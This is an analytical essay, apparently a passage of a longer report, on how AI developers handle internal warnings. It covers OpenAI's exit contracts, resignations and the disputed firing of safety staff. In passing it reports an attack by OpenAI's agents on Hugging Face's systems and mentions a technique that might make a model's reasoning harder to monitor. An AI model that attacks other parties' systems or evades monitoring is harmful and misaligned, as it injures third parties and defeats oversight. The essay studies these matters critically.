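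The signature does not prove, though, that Altman designed the arrangement or approved its use against critics. The agreement runs to more than 50 pages, most of them about tax, transfers and the division of profits, and chief executives sign many documents that they have not read closely. It ties the units to a "general release of claims" and does not mention disparagement. Someone who had read the relevant paragraph would have known that a departing employee could lose vested units, but not that the release would forbid criticism for life. The signature does count against Altman's denial that he knew about the threat to equity.

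In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, stated in a declaration to the court that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the practice. Markov had worked at OpenAI for years, and people have a reason to be careful in what they tell a court. But by then he worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor, and the main public evidence that Altman knew is still the signatures.

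The innocent explanation is that OpenAI adopted standard legal drafting and nobody senior examined it. The release gives this some support, because it looks like a template cut down from another use. Two of its numbered paragraphs contain only a note that they are intentionally blank. One paragraph refers to the employee's "non-competition" obligations under the agreement, which contains none. Another asks the employee to keep the "monetary settlement amount" secret, although the settlement included no money. The release also protects OpenAI's relations with "portfolio companies", a phrase typical of an investment firm's paperwork, though OpenAI had a start-up fund and may have used the phrase deliberately.

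But somebody had also adapted the document. One sentence explains that the word "payment" can refer to equity in OpenAI, and the paragraph on breaches expressly allows the company to recover equity. Those lines are hard to explain as leftovers from an ordinary cash settlement, and a lawyer at some point thought about how to use equity in place of money. The general form of the document may have been standard, but the threat to equity that frightened people was not. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

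If the explanation is true and no executive understood the terms until 2024, then the executives did not plan to silence critics, but the company still would not look generative. For about five years, people leaving OpenAI received a contract that threatened their savings. Some objected in writing, and the staff who dealt with them followed standard procedure. Evidently, either the objections did not reach anyone with the authority and the will to change the contract, or they did and nothing happened. This is much like the unreported near-miss over Iraq, and it belongs in Westrum's bureaucratic column. The secrecy term would have made matters worse by stopping former employees from comparing notes or warning their old colleagues, so leaders were more likely to hear about the problem late.

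The threat about tender offers is harder to blame on a template. Someone made it after a former employee had challenged the first version through a lawyer, so at least one person at OpenAI had considered the objection and looked for another way to apply pressure. The threat is therefore evidence partly separate from the contract. The earlier illustrative probability of a pathological culture, given the contract alone, was 71 per cent. If, among companies with such a contract, half of the pathological ones, a fifth of the bureaucratic ones and a twentieth of the generative ones would respond to a challenge this way, that probability rises to 88 per cent, and the probability of a bureaucratic culture falls to 12 per cent.

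Those chances are guesses, and there is good reason to bring them closer together. Vox could not establish who authorised the threat, and a company lawyer defending a contract may fight hard out of professional habit, without instruction from above. The evidence also concerns OpenAI's leadership, lawyers and human resources staff up to May 2024. It shows little about how a research manager there received a worrying test result from a current employee. A company can listen to its employees and still fear what they will say after they leave. Even so, it would be odd to read these papers as the work of people who trained their messengers.

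### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the dispute moved to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' dealings with investors and pays rewards to whistleblowers. The Washington Post (2024) reported on 13 July that whistleblowers from OpenAI had filed a formal complaint and followed it with a seven-page letter to the commission. They alleged that the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators. According to NDTV, they also said the agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation.

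The published release only partly matches these allegations. According to Whistleblower Network News, the letter said that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses had no exemption for disclosures to the SEC. The 2024 release does have a general exemption for giving information to state and federal agencies, so the complaint may have rested on other agreements or earlier versions. The text gives more support to the allegation about compensation, because the employee waives any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues a claim on the employee's behalf. It is legally unclear whether that covers an SEC reward, since a later paragraph describes the waiver as applying to recovery from OpenAI, and the SEC pays its rewards itself.

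A whistleblower who may lawfully report a company but has signed away the reward still risks their career, without being compensated for it. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes a statement by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on people's right to speak up and be paid for it. Grassley also wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures.

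The SEC does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The complaint gives only one side's case, but the lack of a published decision does not clear OpenAI, because regulators can close a matter or settle on other grounds without explaining why. Even a finding against the company would mainly establish that the terms were unlawful, which could result from either carelessness or vindictiveness.

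### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024, it became public that Anthropic too had asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and not to mention the promise. People who cared about AI safety had generally expected better of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed having signed such an agreement. Nanda received a cash payment for signing and described nothing like OpenAI's threats, but had no equity that Anthropic could have threatened. When Nanda asked to be released from the agreement, Anthropic agreed.

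Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in an online post that the company had never tied terms restricting what departing staff may say to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said the company had come to think this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it, McCandlish added, and Anthropic would not enforce an old agreement against someone who raised safety concerns.

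In the post, McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A commenter replied that the agreements they had seen plainly forbade any mention. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and repeated that people could now talk about them. McCandlish's first statement is a small example of public relations in Westrum's sense, because it made the secrecy sound like an accident of wording.

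Apart from that, the episode fits a bureaucratic culture better than a pathological one. The terms were a default, the company paid for them, and anyone who left without signing lost the severance but nothing they had already earned. Terms this common are weak evidence of any type, though. The timing is more interesting. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic began removing the terms two weeks after the first Vox report about OpenAI and about a month before anyone publicly accused Anthropic of using them. If that date is right, Anthropic checked its own contracts after a competitor's scandal, which Westrum would call a global fix. But the only evidence for the date is Anthropic's word, and the company did not announce the change until people asked.

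OpenAI's contract was worse than Anthropic's, but its remedy was broader, because it released most of its former staff from the promise altogether. Anthropic let everyone disclose the promise and waived it for safety concerns, but continued to honour other obligations and invited people with worries to write to human resources. A former Anthropic employee who wanted to criticise its business practices might therefore have had to ask first.

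### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta has gone further than either company in enforcing such a promise. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of public policy at Facebook, left in 2017 under a severance agreement with a nondisparagement term. In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir highly critical of the company's leaders. Meta called the book false and defamatory and went to arbitration. An emergency arbitrator temporarily barred Wynn-Williams from promoting it or making further disparaging remarks. The order did not settle whether the book was accurate, because a promise not to disparage can cover true statements.

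Enforcing a contract term is more revealing than including one, because somebody has to decide to act against a particular critic. Meta's leaders very likely knew about this case. Their conduct is consistent with suppression, but also with a sincere belief that an author broke an agreement and lied about the company's executives. The case is a poor guide to Meta as an AI developer, because Wynn-Williams worked on policy and left years before the company's present AI effort. It shows how Meta's leadership treats a hostile memoir and is much weaker evidence of how its AI teams treat a failed safety test, although current employees will still have noticed it.

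Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had noncompete terms that barred them from joining a rival for up to a year, while the company kept paying them. A noncompete does not forbid criticism, but it makes leaving slower and less attractive. By Hirschman's reasoning, managers then have less reason to listen to complaints, because staff are less able to threaten to leave. Its obvious purpose, though, is to keep commercial secrets from competitors, and the difference from OpenAI and Anthropic may come mostly from the law. California, where both are based, refuses to enforce nearly all noncompetes, while British courts will enforce reasonable ones. Noncompetes are probably about as common in one of Westrum's types of culture as in another.

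Nondisclosure is the more pressing complaint there. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google DeepMind researchers wanted to be released from nondisclosure agreements that keep them from publicly discussing the dangers of AI. Every developer has a legitimate reason to keep some things confidential, including details that would help someone misuse a model. But a warning about a particular model usually depends on such details. If researchers may call the company reckless but may not describe the test that the model failed, their warnings are less useful.

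### What staff can say now

The developers' publicly stated terms have improved since early 2024. OpenAI says its standard exit papers no longer contain a nondisparagement term, and Anthropic has said that it is removing the term from its own. Both statements are about standard papers, and a company can still negotiate different terms with a particular person. The developers do not routinely publish their contracts, so outsiders mostly learn of a change from the company or from a former employee who has no obligation to stay silent. The "canaries" proposal in the 2024 post therefore invited former OpenAI staff to state publicly that they were under no such obligation.

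Money can also keep people quiet when no contract restricts them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and publicly warned about the dangers of the technology the industry was building. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked units he had already earned, Coxon left before earning any, so Coxon's case doesn't show how Anthropic's exit terms would affect someone with a fortune at stake. A researcher who has spent five years at a developer may own shares worth millions, and will lose some of that money if people believe the researcher's warning and the share price falls, even if the contract permits the warning.

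## Resignation statements by safety researchers

Some researchers have left AI developers despite the money at stake and publicly explained why. Journalists tend to treat these statements as verdicts on a company's safety culture, and some of the researchers use the word "culture" themselves. But most of their complaints are not about what happened to people who brought bad news.

A departing researcher might mean that managers punished her for a warning, ignored it, or listened and then decided against her. Or she might have no particular warning in mind and simply object to the company's strategy. Managers can overrule a researcher under any of Westrum's types, although in a generative company they would usually tell her why. The table sorts nine statements into these four categories.

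| Writer | Developer and date | Main complaint | What it implies about warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety, and the safety team lacked computing power | Overruled, and partly ignored |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, 2024 | The company put profit before safety | Objection to strategy |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Too many limits on what he could publish | Leaders heard him |
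| Steven Adler | OpenAI, January 2025 | AI companies are gambling with humanity's future | Objection to strategy |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set values aside | Unclear |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Plans for advertising | Objection to strategy |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI are both racing | Objection to strategy |
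| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Haste, and learning by trial and error | Mostly about failure |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, November 2026 | Staying ahead of competitors speeds up the race | Objection to strategy |

None of the nine is mainly a complaint about punishment. The best case for neglect is the oldest one.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In mid-2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Lawfare points out that this was a significant commitment, because computing power is the company's main expense. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once.

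Leike explained his resignation on X. His most quoted line, which appears in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Two less famous parts of his explanation are more useful here. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities, as Fortune (2025) recalled when a later researcher left. The leaders evidently knew his views and overruled him on this point. He also said his team had been "struggling for compute" for its research. This is closer to neglect, because the company had publicly promised the team compute and then failed to provide it.

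How far OpenAI fell short is uncertain. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team received only 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI's original announcement offered 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, over four years. If the company meant to spread this evenly, the first year's share would have been 5 per cent of the 2023 total, and a smaller percentage of the growing total. One or two per cent is probably still too little, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 20 per cent suggests. The magazine may also have relied on members of Leike's own team, in which case its figure adds detail to his complaint but doesn't independently confirm it.

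"Neglect", from Westrum's bureaucratic column, seems to best describe how OpenAI's leaders treated this team in 2023 and 2024. Chips were scarce and every team in the company wanted more of them, which could explain the shortfall but not why the public heard about it from a departing employee instead of from OpenAI. Altman graciously replied in public that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", but he did not mention computing power.

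William Saunders, who belonged to the same team and spent three years at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he had not wanted to end up working for the "Titanic of AI". Tangermann, in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, took this to mean that the company was putting profit ahead of safety. Steven Adler, whose departure Fortune reported in January 2025, warned that AI labs were taking a risky gamble. Saunders and Adler were judging the direction of a company or the whole industry. They may well be right, but a company could be heading in that direction even if every warning promptly reached its leaders.

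### A messenger who reached the board

Miles Brundage's statement is more informative, because it was his job to bring OpenAI's leaders unwelcome news. He had worked there for over six years and advised the executives and the board on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he had already told them "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

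This messenger reached the company's leaders, and by his own account they did not much dispute his message. He did not claim that anyone had punished or ignored him, and he recommended OpenAI as a place to work, especially on safety. He also credited his teams with starting the company's programme of outside testing and with driving its first "system cards", the safety reports that accompany new models. These are signs of real influence, but he was less specific about what the leaders did with his later advice, and their agreement with a warning does not show that they acted on it.

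When Brundage left, OpenAI moved most of his AGI Readiness team into other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, gave his departure and the end of the team as two of her reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. In about six months, OpenAI had broken up two teams concerned with the long-term dangers of AI. Its leaders may no longer have wanted to hear from them. But companies often break up a small advisory team when its head leaves, and its members may have had more influence inside the teams that build the products.

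Brundage's one complaint about information was that he could not publish on all the subjects that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much". Others described something similar. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract, spoke of a "chilling effect" in an interview with Fortune (2024). The American Bazaar reported that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left in September 2025, had complained in an internal message that OpenAI had grown more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

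Complaints from three people who left at different times are better evidence than a complaint from one, but the three are not fully independent. OpenAI's economic research team had been part of Brundage's group until shortly before he left, and Cunningham may have worked in it. Their complaints are also mainly about what OpenAI lets the public read, and a company can give its executives a candid report while keeping it off its website. So the pattern is better evidence that OpenAI worries about its reputation than that its leaders avoid bad news, although researchers may stop looking for results they expect never to publish.

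### The departures of February 2026

Within about a week in February 2026, people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for reasons that had little in common, though commentators treated the departures as a single event.

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. Newspapers quoted the words "the world is in peril" from his farewell letter, but in the next sentence he explained that he meant a series of connected crises, not only AI. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma was mostly warm about the company. He praised its willingness to make difficult decisions and "the considerable kindness that pervades our culture". But he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

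Sharma gives no example of this pressure in the letter, but he writes in a footnote that he discussed the problem at greater length in two internal documents, one of them on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He says he wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him.

Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, seems to have proposed changes to how information moves inside the company, which is close to what Westrum studied. It is unclear what became of the proposals. He was proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms", so managers presumably allowed some of it, but he may have asked for more than he got. Outsiders could learn much more from a list of his recommendations and Anthropic's answers than from the letter. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the documents themselves private,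 but it could still publish such a list.

Zoë Hitzig resigned after two years as a researcher at OpenAI, citing "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy. CNN (2026) presented her departure, along with OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive, as a sign of tension between worried researchers and executives eager for revenue. That tension probably exists, but Hitzig objected to a business decision, and leaders can decide to sell advertisements even after listening carefully to every argument against it.

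Two xAI co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other, and at least five other employees announced in the same week that they were leaving, according to the blog Future Humanism (2026). The blog grouped them with people who worked on AI safety. But founders leave start-ups for many reasons, including money, exhaustion and disagreements over products, and a count of departures cannot show that any of them had raised a concern. The departures therefore give no evidence of where xAI belongs in Westrum's typology.

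### Two accounts of Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached by far the largest audience. Fortune (2026) reported that his post on X had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's, and called the two posts "nearly identical". They are quite different as evidence about culture, because Leike described a long disagreement with his superiors and a shortage that affected his team, while Coxon mostly described where he thought the industry was going.

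Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as responsible. Two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of the post.

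Coxon is one of the few people who can compare the two companies from the inside. If Coxon is right, OpenAI's problem is partly one of information, because the people building the models have not absorbed what could go wrong, while people at Anthropic have absorbed it and the company carries on anyway. Anthropic would then be better at spreading bad news, but perhaps not much safer for it. This fits Westrum's point that good information flow helps an organisation reach whatever goals it has. But Coxon was generalising about two workforces and had only four months to get to know one of them.

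Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". This prediction is not evidence that Anthropic had ignored or punished anyone.

Executives at both companies have responded to this sort of criticism by denying that safety and capability inherently conflict. As Nolan summarises their case, more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. This argument is about models and does not address how either company deals with employees who disagree.

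Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, after almost two years, but published nothing about it until late November. Zarkesh had worked on training models to use computers and then led a team that built tools for researchers, so was not strictly a safety researcher. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with sincere motives and some sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But Zarkesh argues that people who believe their company is the most responsible one have a strong argument for keeping it ahead, and that this argument wears down their principles. One of Zarkesh's examples is that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions, regardless of what its competitors did.

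Most of Zarkesh's criticism is about strategy, but one part concerns information in a way that Westrum's table doesn't quite cover. Anthropic justifies building powerful models largely by its distrust of the other companies building them. Zarkesh argues that its staff therefore have a reason to keep thinking badly of those companies, because any good news about OpenAI makes their own work harder to defend. Nobody needs to punish messengers in such a place, since hardly anyone will think of the message. Zarkesh did not fully recognise this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving, so Anthropic had no chance to hear that part of the criticism while Zarkesh worked there.

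Coxon had told Axios about a similar attitude, a sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helps to justify pushing ahead. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if Zarkesh had written first, because by November Coxon's post had been famous for more than two months and Zarkesh had had hundreds of conversations with people in and around the industry since leaving. Distrust of a competitor can also be reasonable. Some of Anthropic's staff used to work at OpenAI, and the exit contracts alone would have given them grounds for distrust.

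### David Robinson and trial and error

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI at first appears to be the most direct evidence, because he called the company's culture "broken". He made the case in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 and again a week later on the radio, in Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Robinson had been at the company for three and a half years. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he led transparency work on its safety team, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he had written the safety reports for 12 launches. A person in that job should know a good deal about what the tests found before each release and how the company chose to describe the results.

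Much of Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI learns by trial and error. Under what the company calls "iterative deployment", it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also thinks the failures are growing as the models become more capable. One of his examples was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

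Robinson's objection belongs in the failure row of Westrum's table, not the messenger row, but it fits awkwardly even there. That row describes how an organisation responds to a failure, and the objection applies even to a company that responds with an inquiry, because that company still needs a failure to learn from. OpenAI could thank every engineer who reported a fault, trace the cause and repair every system that shared it, and it would still be working by trial and error. That is a sensible way to improve a chatbot that is sometimes rude, but it is much harder to defend when a model can break into other companies' networks, since the first failure may do more damage than anyone is prepared to accept.

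According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson would like AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants by planning slowly and building in layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Such a system also needs messengers, because a failed backup is no use if nobody has reported the failure. But a rigid, rule-bound company could install the same backups, and Westrum would probably call it bureaucratic, so a company could move towards Robinson's ideal without becoming more generative.

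His complaint about haste is more closely related to warnings. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it fails to take enough care. A hurried company can lose a warning even if nobody is hostile to it. For example, an engineer's manager might agree that a test looks wrong and plan to look into it after the launch, but then have another launch to prepare. If Robinson saw this kind of neglect, it would count towards classifying the part of OpenAI that prepares releases as bureaucratic in 2026. Even one dated example of a lost warning would make the case much stronger.

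OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Only that last promise directly addresses Robinson's criticism, because the others improve guardrails after a failure, which is the method he was criticising. Constantin notes that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model that same week because it failed the company's own safety tests. That is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI never slows down, although leaders of any Westrum type would have had reason to be careful after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also parted ways with three safety researchers around the same time, but TechCrunch reported no connection to Robinson's resignation.

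### Reasons to trust or doubt the writers

Coxon's equity in OpenAI makes his criticism of that company more believable, because he stood to lose money by making it. Coxon told Axios that shares at Anthropic start to vest after six months, so Zarkesh, who worked there for almost two years, probably had a similar stake. Robinson and Leike may have been in the same position.

A new employer can make a witness less believable. Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for staff and customers. The move could suggest a motive to make OpenAI look bad, but a researcher who honestly thought OpenAI neglected safety, and wanted to keep working on safety, would have had few better places to go. Brundage left the industry, partly to become less biased. He was sure his analysis had been somewhat biased while he worked closely with people at OpenAI. He wrote his statement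 in his last week there, which is a reason to discount his praise a little.

Leike posted his criticism while OpenAI was still using its old exit contract, which gave anyone leaving a strong financial reason to keep quiet or be vague. Confidentiality terms remain, and they discourage specific accusations more than general ones. The statements are mostly about strategy, as we would expect under these constraints even if the writers had specific warnings to describe. Some people leave mainly to escape such constraints. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and later a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, as Fortune recalled in 2026.

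Praise from departing staff needs the same scrutiny as criticism. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic about three months after Leike resigned, wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. This contradicts Leike, unless OpenAI changed its behaviour over the summer, which is possible after so much bad publicity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI amid a controversy over its deal with the Pentagon, still expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team", according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. The engineer's 2025 memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI*, opens by denying that he left because of any "personal drama".

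Compliments like these are weak evidence, because people who leave want good references and many of them like their old colleagues. Sharma praised kindness at Anthropic, but a kind manager can thank an engineer warmly and then forget about her test. A departing researcher's account of a warning that delayed a release, and of what the company did for the person who gave it, would be better evidence, as the story about von Braun's champagne is.

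### How many people left

The only published count of departing safety staff seems to be in a 2024 Fortune article based on an interview with Kokotajlo. By that count, about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, and only about 16 remained in August 2024, a loss of 47 per cent. At an illustrative turnover rate of 15 per cent a year, an ordinary team of 30 would lose four or five people.

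The count has weaknesses. Kokotajlo was a critic who had left in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from other people. The total also depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. Leike had once said the Superalignment team alone had about 20 people. But Fortune named eight people who had left besides Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo, so there is little doubt that the group shrank a lot. Some probably left because others did. When a team loses both its leaders and the company then dissolves it, several resignations can follow from one decision.

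Even so, the exodus may be better evidence than most of the statements, because it includes people who said nothing. Suppose a safety group loses half its members in this way at 30 per cent of pathological companies, 30 per cent of bureaucratic ones and 10 per cent of generative ones. If the three types were equally likely initially, the probability that the company is generative falls from 33 to 14 per cent, and the probability of each other type rises to 43 per cent. On these guesses, the departures count against a generative culture but don't help to choose between the other two. Kokotajlo's explanation was that OpenAI was marginalising people who worked on AGI safety, which sounds more like neglect than punishment.

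This applies to one group at OpenAI in one year. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that most of the company's employees seemed content in mid-2024 and that its jobs were still highly sought after. Both accounts can be true if people's experience depended partly on which part of the organization they worked in, as it did in the Norwegian hospital.

Evidence about departures from Anthropic is limited to impressions. Zarkesh wrote that not many people leave, and Nolan wrote that the company had largely avoided public rebukes from former staff before Coxon's. Low turnover would be expected if leaders listened, but also if the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, whatever its leaders were like. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appears to have published the size of its safety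 team or how many people leave it each year.

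## Dismissals whose reasons are disputed

The researchers who resigned did not mainly complain of punishment, so dismissals are the obvious place to look for it. Dismissal is the closest workplace equivalent to being "shot" in Westrum's sense. It is also clearly the company's decision, whereas outsiders can only guess how much managers pushed a researcher to resign.

Outsiders don't know why the employee was dismissed. The employer holds the messages, access logs, written policies and records of how it treated other people who did the same thing, and it chooses which to reveal. It may have a decent motive for revealing little, such as protecting a colleague who complained. The dismissed employee knows her own side and tells the most flattering part of it. Most employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, so a written explanation may not exist.

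One act can also be both a warning and a leak. Suppose the engineer who found the faulty nerve-agent test sends twenty of the model's answers to a chemist she knows at a university and asks whether the instructions would work. She would say she was checking a danger before raising the alarm, while the company's security staff would say she had sent dangerous, unpublished material to someone outside the company. Both descriptions are accurate, and if the company dismisses her the next week, the public will hear the first from her and the second from a spokesperson.

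### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on "chain-of-thought monitorability", which is how well people can catch a model's bad behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

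OpenAI has given a consistent general reason for the dismissals but almost no details. A spokesperson said the three had broken company policies and "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Eight days later, the company posted on X that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not say what information the three had allegedly mishandled or who had received it.

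The researchers were more specific. The table draws on their letter and on *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him aloud but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still working out |
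| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | He gives his own view of the motive, which is that the three put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | Board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

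Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October as a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee safety at the company: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also asked it to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask for their jobs back.

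They denied leaking material to The Information, which had run a story on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that the story had damaged their own attempt to agree limits on such techniques with other companies. They had also heard a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but said that nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it.

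The letter does not describe any particular warning that managers resented, which is odd for a complaint about a punished messenger. The three wrote that until the week of their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had some reason to exaggerate the contrast, but people who have just lost their jobs don't usually flatter the employer, so this is decent evidence that OpenAI's safety staff felt fairly free to speak for most of 2026. By their own account, Korbak and Balesni were carrying information between OpenAI and outsiders. This is closer to the row of Westrum's table about links between units, which pathological organisations discourage, although Westrum meant links inside an organisation.

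### Whether there was a breach

Later reports gave a reason for the dismissals that the three had not mentioned in their letter. OpenAI reportedly looked at their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

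A change in an employer's explanation for a dismissal can suggest that the first explanation was a pretext, and American courts sometimes treat it that way. The evidence is weak here because the new reason came from press reports, not from a change in OpenAI's official account. The company may also have had several reasons and told each person only one.

Disappearing messages may have erased the evidence of whether the three sent model designs to Greenblatt, which makes the question harder for both sides to settle. Many security-minded people use them for every conversation. But a company can reasonably forbid them for work, and using them would then be a breach even if no secrets were leaked. OpenAI's phrase "mishandled sensitive information" might describe either a leak or a breach of such a rule, and a leak would be much more serious.

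Korbak's case depends mainly on what he was allowed to say. Anyone helping METR investigate an attack had to tell it things the public did not know. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while Korbak and colleagues say the policies for this investigation were "being developed in real time". Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about outsiders but nobody had decided how it applied to investigators the company had invited in. The written policy in force that summer and any instructions Korbak received about METR would do much to settle this.

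Wang's account should be the easiest to check. If she asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a dated ticket, and her message to the executive should show how quickly she admitted the mistake. If the account is complete, OpenAI dismissed someone over a mistake she had reported herself, which British Airways promised its crews it would not normally do. OpenAI may know something that her account leaves out, for instance that she read other emails, but it has not said so publicly.

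### Whether the penalty matched past practice

A proven breach would not rule out retaliation, because a company can enforce a commonly broken rule only against people who annoy its leadership. It is therefore useful to check how the company treated other staff who did the same thing. For OpenAI, this means asking whether it dismissed engineers who had used disappearing messages to talk about work with friends at other companies, or recruiters who had kept access to an executive's inbox.

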